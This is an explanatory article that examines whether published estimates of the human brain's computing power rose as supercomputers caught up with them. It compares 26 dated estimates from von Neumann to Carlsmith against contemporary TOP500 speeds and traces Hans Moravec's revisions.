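# Did estimates of the brain's computing power rise as computers caught up with them?

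## What a brain compute estimate is and how upward drift could be shown

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does, or to copy how the brain does it. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, gives a range of published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸, so the highest is 10¹⁶ times the lowest.

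Brain compute estimates have mattered mainly for forecasting. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute all used one to predict when AI would arrive, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*. Computers have become faster for a given price at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster can extend the trend to the year when an affordable machine matches the estimate for the brain, and expect machines of human ability around that year or some time after it. If the year passes and machines still fall short, either the forecast was wrong or the machines lacked something other than hardware. But a forecaster who raises the estimate each time computers come near it keeps postponing that year, so the forecast can never fail. Critics suspect this happened, while defenders reply that the estimates changed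 because neuroscientists learned more about the brain.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that computing power grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on which computers are counted. A single tenfold rise in the brain estimate would therefore delay the date when computers are forecast to reach it by only about five years. To keep the target permanently out of reach, a forecaster would have to raise the estimate tenfold every four to six years.

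### Counting spikes, or scaling up a program

The human brain contains about 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists call the expected size of that change the synapse's weight.

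The fullest review of the subject is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes the commonest way of getting from these parts to a number, which is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and charge a fixed number of operations for each arrival:

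operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per spike at a synapse

With round numbers, 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 operation comes to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The last factor, the number of operations per spike, is the least obvious. The case for setting it at one is that a spike's immediate effect is to add the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage, and an addition is one operation. Someone who thinks the rise and fall of the voltage over the following milliseconds also matters will count dozens of operations. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, ten spikes per second and a hundred operations per spike, all values that serious authors have considered, the same formula gives 10¹⁸ operations per second.

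The estimate also depends on how operations are counted. The formula counts them only at synapses that a spike reaches, but some simulations update every synapse at each time step. At a thousand steps per second and one operation per update, the 10¹⁴ synapses of the worked example require 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is a thousand times the formula's result, and the increase comes from the counting method rather than from any new finding about the brain.

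Estimates that count the brain's parts and events in this way are called mechanistic. Carlsmith lists nine authors who used some variant of the formula. Their results run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and he traces most of the spread to different guesses at synapse numbers and firing rates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a method and all nine estimates are unreliable if that method is wrong.

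A functional estimate scales up from the computing power an existing program needs to do the job of one part of the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

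Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is a weak step. Carlsmith puts the ratio of brain to retina between a thousand and a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the same retina estimate of a billion supports brain estimates from 10¹² to 10¹⁵. The retina also does more than Moravec accounted for, including adapting to changes in light and anticipating motion. Both worked examples arrive at 10¹⁴, but their agreement is not very reassuring because each result could change greatly under different assumptions.

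### Units that do not quite match

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second. These are operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers that a computer stores in a form close to scientific notation. In 2020 a V100, a processor costing about $10,000, ran at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Older authors used operations, calculations or MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The rough rule is to count one instruction or calculation as one FLOP, so 1 MIPS becomes 10⁶ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom compared MIPS and FLOP/s across several decades of computers and found that the two rise nearly in proportion, but that the conversion rate varies by at least a factor of a hundred. A hundredfold gap between an old figure in MIPS and a newer one in FLOP/s may therefore come from the conversion alone.

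Estimates that start from bits are even harder to compare. Among the estimates Carlsmith collected, Robert Freitas in 1996 counted 10¹⁴ bits per second and divided by the 64-bit words of a supercomputer to get about 10¹² FLOP/s. Two years later, Bostrom allowed five bits for each signal and treated every bit as an operation, to get 10¹⁷ operations per second. Reviewers also sometimes disagree about what a source claimed. For Jack Tuszynski's 2006 estimate, which counts operations in the protein tubes inside cells, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10²⁸ FLOP/s and Carlsmith lists 10²¹. The top of the range AI Impacts reports matches the higher figure.

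### Enough, a copy, or an equivalent

People who ask about the brain's computing power may want to know how much is needed to match its performance, how much is needed to copy its mechanism, or how much is "equivalent" to it. Carlsmith uses a story about a bridge to distinguish these questions.

Carlsmith's main conclusions are about how much computing power is enough to match the brain, which could be far more than the minimum. Similarly, if an old brick bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to bridge that river, but a cleverer design might need far fewer, and counting the old bricks doesn't show how many fewer. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. Both numbers come from the same paragraph, but a reader who plotted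 10¹⁵ as one author's view and 10²¹ as a later author's would see a millionfold rise.

The computing power needed to copy a brain depends on how detailed the copy must be. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which reproduces its internal chain of causes at a chosen level of detail. They estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model that averages over groups of neurons, 10¹⁸ for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10²² for a model that tracks currents and voltages within each cell, and 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. These estimates span 28 orders of magnitude, though all four come from the same table and the same year.

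Simulating a computer chip part by part can likewise take far more computation than the chip itself performs. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Carlsmith points out that someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, when the chip performs only 10¹⁴. A mechanistic estimate of the brain could overshoot in the same way, and nobody yet understands the brain well enough to say by how much. It could also undershoot, if the parts counted leave out something that matters.

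Carlsmith began his project expecting to find an agreed meaning for "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" and came to doubt that there was one. Similarly, he considers it ill-posed to ask how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to until the person asking explains what the comparison is for. He is not sure which meaning Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, though he finds some support for the reading that they meant matching performance. Without an agreed meaning, an author can switch from estimating what it takes to match the brain's performance to estimating what it takes to copy the brain, and the number can then grow a thousandfold without anyone changing their mind. Upward drift in the strict sense is a rise over time in the central values, the single figures that authors think most likely, of estimates that answer the same question.

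### Four tests for a revision

A suspected drift needs checking against dated figures, which can be much less tidy than the story told about them. Physicists tell a similar story of drift about the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's 1913 value was slightly too low because he had the wrong value for the viscosity of air, and later experimenters are said to have moved towards the right answer in small steps because none of them wanted to stray far from a famous result. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* lists the published values by year. It identifies only two experiments by other methods that seem tied to Millikan's low value, and the error bar of one includes the modern figure.

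For brain compute estimates, four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Did the same author revise the same quantity?
2. Did the revision come before or after machines reached the old figure?
3. Was the stated reason independent of hardware?
4. Did the author treat evidence for lower figures like evidence for higher ones?

Following one author's estimates over time separates revisions from changes in who is making the estimates. If roboticists supply most of the early figures and people who run detailed brain simulations supply most of the later ones, the average can rise even though nobody has revised an estimate. Central values also have to be compared with each other, not with the ends of a range. Carlsmith treats 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as a plausible range for how much computing power is enough, and gives a median of about 10¹⁵ for one type of brain model. Comparing the top of that range, instead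 of the median, with an earlier author's best guess would make the later figure about 100 times higher.

An estimate's timing can be measured by its hardware ratio, which is the estimate divided by the speed of the fastest computer in the year of publication. In June 2008 the fastest supercomputer ran at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons gives a ratio of about 1,000. A ratio below 1 means that machines have passed the estimate. However, an author may have had a different machine in mind than the fastest one. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that by the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded 10 trillion operations per second, his earlier estimate for the whole brain, but that roboticists could not use them.

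It can be hard to judge whether a reason for raising an estimate is independent of hardware. "Computers at the old figure still cannot think" is not independent. It is also a weak reason, because Carlsmith's "enough" presupposes the right software, so the failure of a fast machine without that software is poor evidence against the figure. A new measurement of synapses seems more independent, but faster hardware can also help cause a correct revision. Carlsmith observes that some models of neurons may get little attention because they take too much computation to work with. If faster computers let researchers run those models, and the models predict real neurons better, the estimate could rise for a good reason. The test is whether the new evidence would persuade someone who didn't know how fast computers were.

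Whether an author weighs evidence even-handedly depends on where they place the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the brain's full biophysical complexity and want evidence that any of it can be left out. Neuroscience is too unsettled to provide either kind of evidence very often, so an estimate depends heavily on its starting point, and an author who begins with complexity will mostly find reasons to raise it. Even-handedness therefore shows most clearly in how an author treats findings that would lower the estimate, such as lower firing rates or signs that many neurons carry the same information. An author who adds a factor of ten as soon as a study of dendrites appears, but never removes one for a lower firing rate, is not weighing the two alike.

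Goalpost-moving, in which an author raises the estimate because machines have reached it, should produce a recognisable pattern. The hardware ratio falls towards 1, the author raises the central value, the ratio jumps back up, and the cycle repeats some years later. The author would tend to justify each increase with reasons they could have given long before.

Genuine revisions would follow discoveries about the brain, regardless of the state of computers, and a reader could usually trace each change to one factor in the formula or one step in the scaling. Some revisions should also lower the estimate. An unbiased author can't predict the direction of the next revision, so a long run of increases is suspicious. A short run isn't, because two increases in a row would happen a quarter of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely.

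When an author has changed the question, the estimate may jump by several orders of magnitude at once, and the old figure remains a fair answer to the old question. The wording usually changes too, from matching the brain to simulating or emulating it. Such a jump can easily coincide with faster machines, because researchers have more reason to estimate the compute needed for a finer model once a coarser one is within reach. Timing alone cannot distinguish a changed question from goalpost-moving, so the comparison has to begin with what each author was trying to estimate.

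## The published estimates in order of date

Nobody seems to have argued in full that the estimates drifted upward, by comparing dated estimates with the computers of each year. The claim circulates as an impression, and the people who have come closest to making it in print were proposing higher estimates themselves. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard put the brain at 10²³ calculations per second. He concluded that computers were therefore "much farther away" from matching it than Kurzweil and Moravec had thought. Open Philanthropy quotes the passage in the endnotes to Carlsmith's review.

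Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, holds that microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, process information. In the Skeptiko interview *133. Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he said that each neuron has 10⁸ tubulins, the proteins that make up the tubes, and that each tubulin switches 10⁷ times a second. That comes to 10²⁶ operations per second for the whole brain, compared with the 10¹⁵ or so that he attributed to AI researchers. He described the difference as "pushing the goalpost way, way downstream into the future". The New Atlantis reported a lower figure, 10²⁵, from his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

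Neither man raised his own estimate because machines had reached it, as critics suspect, although Hameroff's choice of words may suggest that he did. Both argued from the contents of cells. In 2002 the fastest computer was still short of Moravec's 10¹⁴ and far short of Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶.

Journalism may have given ordinary readers the impression that the estimates were rising. Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) gave about 30 petaflops (3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) as "roughly the consensus estimate" of the brain's power. Anyone who remembered Moravec's figure from twenty years earlier would have concluded that the consensus had risen 300-fold. There was no consensus, though. Of the six estimates published between 2015 and 2020, three are 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and only one is near 30 petaflops.

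### Twenty-six estimates and the computers of their day

The two main collections of estimates are an appendix to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute and the literature section of Carlsmith's review. Most of the estimates in the table below come from one or both. The table omits limits derived from thermodynamics, which cap what a brain could compute but don't estimate what it does compute. It also lacks Moravec's 1976 figure, which is in neither collection, and more recent figures such as Kurzweil's from 2024, because the later collection dates from 2020.

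Few of the authors are neuroscientists. John von Neumann was a mathematician who helped design early electronic computers. Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), is interested in nanotechnology, as are Freitas and Eric Drexler. Carver Mead and Rahul Sarpeshkar built electronic circuits modelled on nerve cells. Alan Dix and Tim Dettmers are computer scientists, and Max Tegmark, like Tuszynski, is a physicist. Nuno Martins led a team that tallied the brain region by region. Only Henry Markram and Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan's group at IBM ran large brain simulations. Malickas used the usual method of multiplying neurons, synapses and firing rates.

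Computer speeds from 1993 onwards come mainly from TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, a test called Linpack. *Fastest supercomputer by year* fills some gaps. No such list exists for earlier years, so the figure for the end of the 1980s, roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, assumes steady growth between the Cray-1 of 1976, which ran at about 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, and the first machine to top the TOP500 list, in June 1993, which ran at 6 × 10¹⁰. The comparison for 1958 uses a military computer that executed 75,000 instructions per second.

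| Year | Author | Estimate per second | Unit | Kind | Fastest computer | Hardware ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | von Neumann | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | bits | mechanistic | 7.5 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁶ |
| 1988 | Moravec | 10¹³ | calculations | functional | ~10¹⁰ | 1,000 |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10¹³–10¹⁶ | operations | several | ~10¹⁰ | 30,000 |
| 1990 | Mead | 10¹⁶ | complex operations | mechanistic | ~2 × 10¹⁰ | 500,000 |
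| 1996 | Freitas | 10¹² | FLOP | mechanistic | 4 × 10¹¹ | 3 |
| 1997 | Sarpeshkar | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | synaptic operations | mechanistic | 1.3 × 10¹² | 3,000 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10¹⁷ | operations | mechanistic | 1.3 × 10¹² | 70,000 |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10¹⁴ | instructions | functional | 1.3 × 10¹² | 70 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | calculations | mechanistic | 2.4 × 10¹² | 8,000 |
| 2002 | Thagard | 10²³ | calculations | mechanistic (proteins) | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁹ |
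| 2005 | Dix | 10¹⁶ | synaptic operations | mechanistic | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 40 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10¹⁴–10¹⁶ | calculations | functional | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4 |
| 2006 | Tuszynski | 10²⁸ | FLOP | mechanistic (microtubules) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 2007 | Malickas | 10¹⁵–10¹⁸ | synaptic operations | mechanistic | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 60 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ | FLOP | emulation | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 |
| 2009 | Ananthanarayanan and colleagues | over 10¹⁸ | FLOP | emulation | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 600 |
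| 2010 | Sarpeshkar | 6 × 10¹⁶ | FLOP | mechanistic | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 20 |
| 2012 | Martins and colleagues | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | bits | mechanistic | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3 |
| 2012 | Markram | 10¹⁸ | operations | emulation | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 60 |
| 2012 | Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | calculations | functional | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.006 |
| 2015 | Dettmers | 10²¹ | FLOP | mechanistic | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 30,000 |
| 2015 | AI Impacts | 9 × 10¹⁵–3.4 × 10¹⁷ | FLOP | communication | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2 |
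| 2017 | Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | FLOP | mechanistic | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 0.01 |
| 2018 | Markram | 4 × 10²⁹ | FLOP | emulation (molecules) | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹² |
| 2019 | Drexler | 10¹⁵ | FLOP | functional | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.008 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | FLOP | mechanistic | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.002 |

Where an author gave a range, the ratio uses its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so 10¹³–10¹⁶ counts as 3 × 10¹⁴. The ratios also count every bit, calculation and synaptic operation as one FLOP, which makes the estimates look more comparable than they are.

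### What the authors counted

Von Neumann's estimate is the lowest in the table because he counted neurons and ignored synapses. He treated each nerve cell as a receptor that registers about 14 distinct impressions a second, took each impression as one bit, and multiplied by 10¹⁰ cells. If he had also multiplied by 1,000 synapses per neuron, he would have got about 10¹⁴ bits per second, which is what Freitas had in 1996 before he divided by 64. Most of the apparent rise between 1958 and the 1990s therefore comes from counting synapses.

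Merkle tried three methods in one short article. The first was the usual synapse count, in which 10¹⁵ synapses at ten impulses a second give 10¹⁶ operations a second. The second started from the retina, allowing 100 additions, 100 times a second, for each of the million fibres in the optic nerve. He multiplied this by 100 to 10,000, the ratio of nerve cells in the brain to nerve cells in the retina, and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second, which he thought agreed well with Moravec's estimate. The agreement is partly luck, since Merkle credited the retina with ten times as much computation as Moravec did and scaled it up by a much smaller factor.

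His third method used energy. A nerve impulse in an insulated fibre jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart, and he calculated that each jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He allowed 10 of the brain's 25 watts for computation, enough for at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. To convert jumps into synaptic operations, he needed the distance between synapses. He reasoned that a person can recognise an image in a tenth of a second, during which a signal travels about 100 millimetres and has time to cross at most 100 synapses in a row. So he assumed one synapse per millimetre. Carlsmith, in the Open Philanthropy endnotes, could not tell what justified that assumption. It does look like the weakest step in the estimate, because it treats the maximum of 100 synapses as typical.

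Merkle settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. He also mentioned a machine under construction at IBM that would perform 10¹² per second by 1991, although no computer on the TOP500 list reached that speed until 1997. He expected hardware to overtake the brain soon, but he kept the high synapse count in his range, even though using only the estimate based on the retina would have brought the target nearer.

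Mead's total of 10¹⁶ should be 10¹⁷ on his own assumptions of 10¹⁶ synapses, each receiving about ten nerve pulses a second. Thagard also multiplied wrongly. He proposed treating every protein in the brain as a small processor, and gave their number as a billion times 100 billion, "or 10¹⁷", but the product is 10²⁰. He then supposed that each processor might influence a million others, because hormones reach far more cells than synapses do, and arrived at 10²³. The correct product is 10²⁶. Thagard admitted that he did not know how to estimate the number of cells a hormone could influence.

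Tuszynski reached 10²⁸ by giving each neuron about a gigabyte of microtubule states, multiplying by ten billion neurons, and letting every state change about once a nanosecond. The estimate assumes that these changes do computational work. If they only help maintain the cell, a program could match the brain without simulating them. Carlsmith's main text gives 10²¹, probably a transcription error, since the passage he quotes in his endnotes has 10²⁸. A similar error seems to have affected Thagard's 10²³.

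Martins and colleagues were much more careful with their inputs. They added up different types of neuron in different regions and found that synapses process 4.3 × 10¹⁵ spikes a second, which they converted to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 13 bits per spike. Their stated uncertainty of around 20% covers the inputs but doesn't cover how many operations a computer needs to handle a bit.

The AI Impacts estimate is unusual in starting from communication. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) argues that moving information around often slows large computers down and may limit the brain as well. The measure is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links a computer can follow each second as it searches a network. If neurons are the points of the network and synapses the links, each spike arriving at a synapse follows one link. Grace multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 ×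 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer on that test managed 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, so the estimate ranged from about level with it to about thirty times faster.

To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that they perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each link they can follow. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At one FLOP per spike, the same spike count would have given 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴. The extra factor of 500 comes from how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in supercomputers, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar balance. If engineers later built machines with more arithmetic for each unit of communication, the estimate for the brain would rise even if no one had learned anything new about the brain. This method ties the brain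 estimate to the hardware more directly than any other in the table, though nothing suggests that AI Impacts chose it for that reason.

In 1997 Sarpeshkar multiplied 4.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 7.5 spikes a second to get 3.6 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. In 2010 he used half as many synapses and 5 spikes a second, which gives 1.2 × 10¹⁵. But he now counted each operation as at least 50 FLOP: one for multiplying by the weight, 40 for the signal's rise and fall over 20 milliseconds, and about ten for learning. The total came to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. This figure was 17 times his earlier one, which could look suspicious because the fastest computer had by then come within a factor of 1.4 of the 1997 estimate. However, his estimate of synaptic operations had fallen by two thirds. The figure rose because he converted synaptic operations to FLOP, which he had not attempted before.

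### Medians by period

The three estimates from 1988 to 1990 have a median of 3 × 10¹⁴. The five from 1996 to 1999 have a median of 3.6 × 10¹⁵ (10¹², 10¹⁴, 3.6 × 10¹⁵, 2 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷). The eleven from 2002 to 2012 have a median of 6 × 10¹⁶ (10¹⁴, 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶, 3 × 10¹⁶, 5.5 × 10¹⁶, 6 × 10¹⁶, three at 10¹⁸, 10²³ and 10²⁸). The last six, from 2015 to 2020, have a median of 7 × 10¹⁵ (three at 10¹⁵, 5.5 × 10¹⁶, 10²¹ and 4 × 10²⁹), taken as the midpoint of the middle two on a logarithmic scale.

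| Estimates included | 1988–1990 | 1996–1999 | 2002–2012 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 × 10¹⁴ (3) | 4 × 10¹⁵ (5) | 6 × 10¹⁶ (11) | 7 × 10¹⁵ (6) |
| All except proteins, microtubules and molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ (3) | 4 × 10¹⁵ (5) | 6 × 10¹⁶ (9) | 10¹⁵ (5) |
| Mechanistic, without emulations | 10¹⁶ (2) | 8 × 10¹⁵ (4) | 6 × 10¹⁶ (6) | 10¹⁵ (3) |
| Mechanistic, without emulations, proteins or microtubules | 10¹⁶ (2) | 8 × 10¹⁵ (4) | 4 × 10¹⁶ (4) | 10¹⁵ (3) |
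| Functional | 10¹³ (2) | 10¹⁴ (1) | 3 × 10¹⁴ (2) | 10¹⁵ (1) |

The number of estimates is in brackets. Merkle's synapse count goes into the mechanistic rows and his retina estimate into the functional row.

The median estimate rose about 200-fold between the late 1980s and the 2000s and then fell. The extreme protein and microtubule estimates hardly affect the medians, because a median doesn't depend on how far away the extremes are. But Markram's 2018 estimate for a molecular simulation, the only one of its kind in its period, raises the last median from 10¹⁵ to 7 × 10¹⁵ because that period has so few estimates.

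The mechanistic estimates did not rise steadily. Merkle's and Mead's estimates from synapse counts were already 10¹⁶ around 1990, ten times higher than the median for 2015 to 2020. The overall median for the late 1980s is low because it includes retina-based estimates. Mechanistic estimates rose temporarily in the 2000s, partly because Dix assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second and Malickas assumed up to 1,000, whereas Merkle, Mead and Freitas had assumed ten.

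The functional estimates rose a hundredfold over three decades, which is the best evidence for drift in the table. The evidence is thin because the row contains only six estimates from four authors, and two are Kurzweil's, whose central values went down. The last increase also comes from comparing different kinds of estimate. Drexler argued that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would equal or exceed the brain, so his figure is an upper bound, while Moravec's were best guesses. If Drexler's best guess was 10¹⁴, the functional estimates have not risen since 1998.

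Small editorial decisions can change these medians substantially. In 2005 Kurzweil thought 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second were likely to be enough to match the brain's function, and he gave 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for simulating it in more detail. Entering the upper bound in the table would raise the median for 2002 to 2012 from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Carlsmith dates Malickas's obscure estimate to 2007, but Sandberg and Bostrom date it to 1996. Using the 1996 date would raise the same median from 6 × 10¹⁶ to about 2 × 10¹⁷.

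Both collections also attribute 10¹⁴ to Moravec's 1988 book, although Moravec later recalled his earlier estimate as 10¹³, so a reader who relied on them would miss his revision. Sandberg and Bostrom's table includes an undated estimate by Seitz of 2 × 10¹² synaptic operations per second, but the assumptions listed beside it multiply to at least 4 × 10¹⁶. The collections are not independent checks on each other, because Carlsmith drew on Sandberg and Bostrom's table and AI Impacts reproduced it, while remarking that some of the estimates did not look credible.

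Estimates differ more within each period than between periods. Those from the late 1990s differ by a factor of 100,000, and those from 2002 to 2012 differ by a factor of 10,000 even without the estimates based on proteins and microtubules. The largest difference between any two of the overall medians is 200-fold, which could be due to which few authors happened to publish in a given decade.

### How far ahead of the machines

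Hardware ratios give a clearer answer, because computers changed so much more than the estimates did. The TOP500 list dates most of the crossings.

| Speed passed (FLOP/s) | Date | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | November 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel |
| 10¹² | June 1997 | ASCI Red |
| 10¹³ | June 2002 | Earth Simulator |
| 10¹⁴ | June 2005 | BlueGene/L |
| 10¹⁵ | June 2008 | Roadrunner |
| 10¹⁶ | November 2011 | K Computer |
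| 10¹⁷ | June 2018 | Summit |
| 10¹⁸ | June 2022 | Frontier |

ADMIN Magazine's *El Capitan Heads the Latest TOP500 Supercomputer List* confirms the last crossing, reporting that Frontier reached 10¹⁸ first, followed by Aurora and then El Capitan. Over the whole run, the fastest computer's speed grew tenfold about every four years. The estimates grew tenfold only about every eight years, even during their steepest climb, from the late 1980s to the middle of the 2002–2012 period. That was about half the rate needed to keep the brain out of computers' reach.

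The median hardware ratio fell in every period, from about 30,000 in 1988–1990 to 3,000, then 60, then roughly 0.1 in 2015–2020. If estimates rose as computers caught up with them, the ratio should jump back up as it nears 1. Some estimates, including Dettmers's, were far above the computers of their year, but Kurzweil in 2012, Tegmark, Drexler and Carlsmith all published estimates that the fastest computer had already passed, by factors of roughly 90 to 400. Tegmark offered his mainly to illustrate the method, so it carries less weight than the other three.

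Computers passed Freitas's 10¹² the year after he published it and Moravec's 10¹⁴ after seven years, but took twenty years to pass Bostrom's 10¹⁷. According to TOP500 (2026), the fastest computer in November 2026 was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That exceeds 22 of the 26 estimates, if "over 10¹⁸" for Ananthanarayanan's simulation means only slightly over. The four higher estimates are Thagard's, Tuszynski's, Dettmers's and Markram's from 2018.

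Linpack, however, overstates the speed these machines reach in practical use. On HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data in and out of memory, LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. Dettmers made the same kind of adjustment when he compared his estimate with the fastest computer of July 2013, using a practical speed of 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of the Linpack result of 3.4 × 10¹⁶. Dividing every machine's speed by 100 would delay each crossing by about eight years and raise the median ratio for 2015 to 2020 from 0.1 to about 10, but the decline from one period to the next would be just as steep.

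## Hans Moravec's three figures, 1976 to 1998

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s, 10¹³ in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and 10¹⁴ in *Robot* (1998). No other author's estimate rose as clearly. His forecast dates also moved later. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain's power in about ten years, and by 1988 he expected an affordable machine to do so between 2020 and 2030.

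### A million PDP-10s

Moravec came to the question as a student at Stanford, where he was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he complains that the program needed several minutes to process each picture. It ran on a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which executed just under a million instructions per second. He decided that the machine was far too slow and tried to work out how much faster it needed to be.

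Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the PDP-10 with the brain in two ways. The first treats computation as unpredictable change. If a device can move to any of N equally likely states in its next step, the step is worth log₂ N bits, and dividing by the time it takes gives the device's power in bits per second. Moravec assumed that a human nervous system has 40 billion neurons, that each is either firing or not firing, and that each can switch once a millisecond:

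40 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 10⁻³ seconds = 4 × 10¹³ bits per second

In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute any of 32 instructions on any of 16 registers and any of 262,144 memory locations. Each such choice carries 27 bits of information, so the machine's power was at most 27 million bits per second. But many orderings of the same instructions produce the same result, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 8.5 million. By this measure, the brain equalled nearly five million PDP-10s, which Moravec rounded to "about a million".

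Moravec assumed every neuron could switch a thousand times a second because he saw no reason why it couldn't, so his result describes what the brain's wiring would allow rather than what neurons usually do. Like von Neumann, he also left out synapses. These two choices happen to cancel, since the usual formula also gives 4 × 10¹³ with 40 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses each and one spike per second.

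Moravec's second method started from vision. He treated the eye as sending the brain ten pictures a second, each with a million points, one for every fibre in the optic nerve. The visual cortex, which processes these pictures, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as picking out edges. So he supposed that it performs a thousand operations on each picture, or 10,000 a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one operation, so matching human vision alone would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

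A million PDP-10s come to about 10¹² instructions per second, the figure Moravec gave in 2004 when he looked back on his estimates. His 1988 estimate was ten times higher, but this first tenfold rise depends on rounding five million machines down to one million. Without the rounding, the starting point is about 5 × 10¹², and the estimate only doubled. If each of the 4 × 10¹³ bits is counted as an operation, the 1988 estimate was a quarter of the earlier one.

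### A dispute about whether hardware mattered

In the 1970s Moravec's colleagues thought even 10¹² far too high. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, replied to the essay within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy 1976). He thought that good enough programs could bring the computers of the day up to human intelligence, and possibly to human standards of vision. He also doubted that the existing ideas in AI would be enough even with a billionfold increase in computing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He thought AI lacked theory, and according to Moravec he used to joke that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. But he accepted that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

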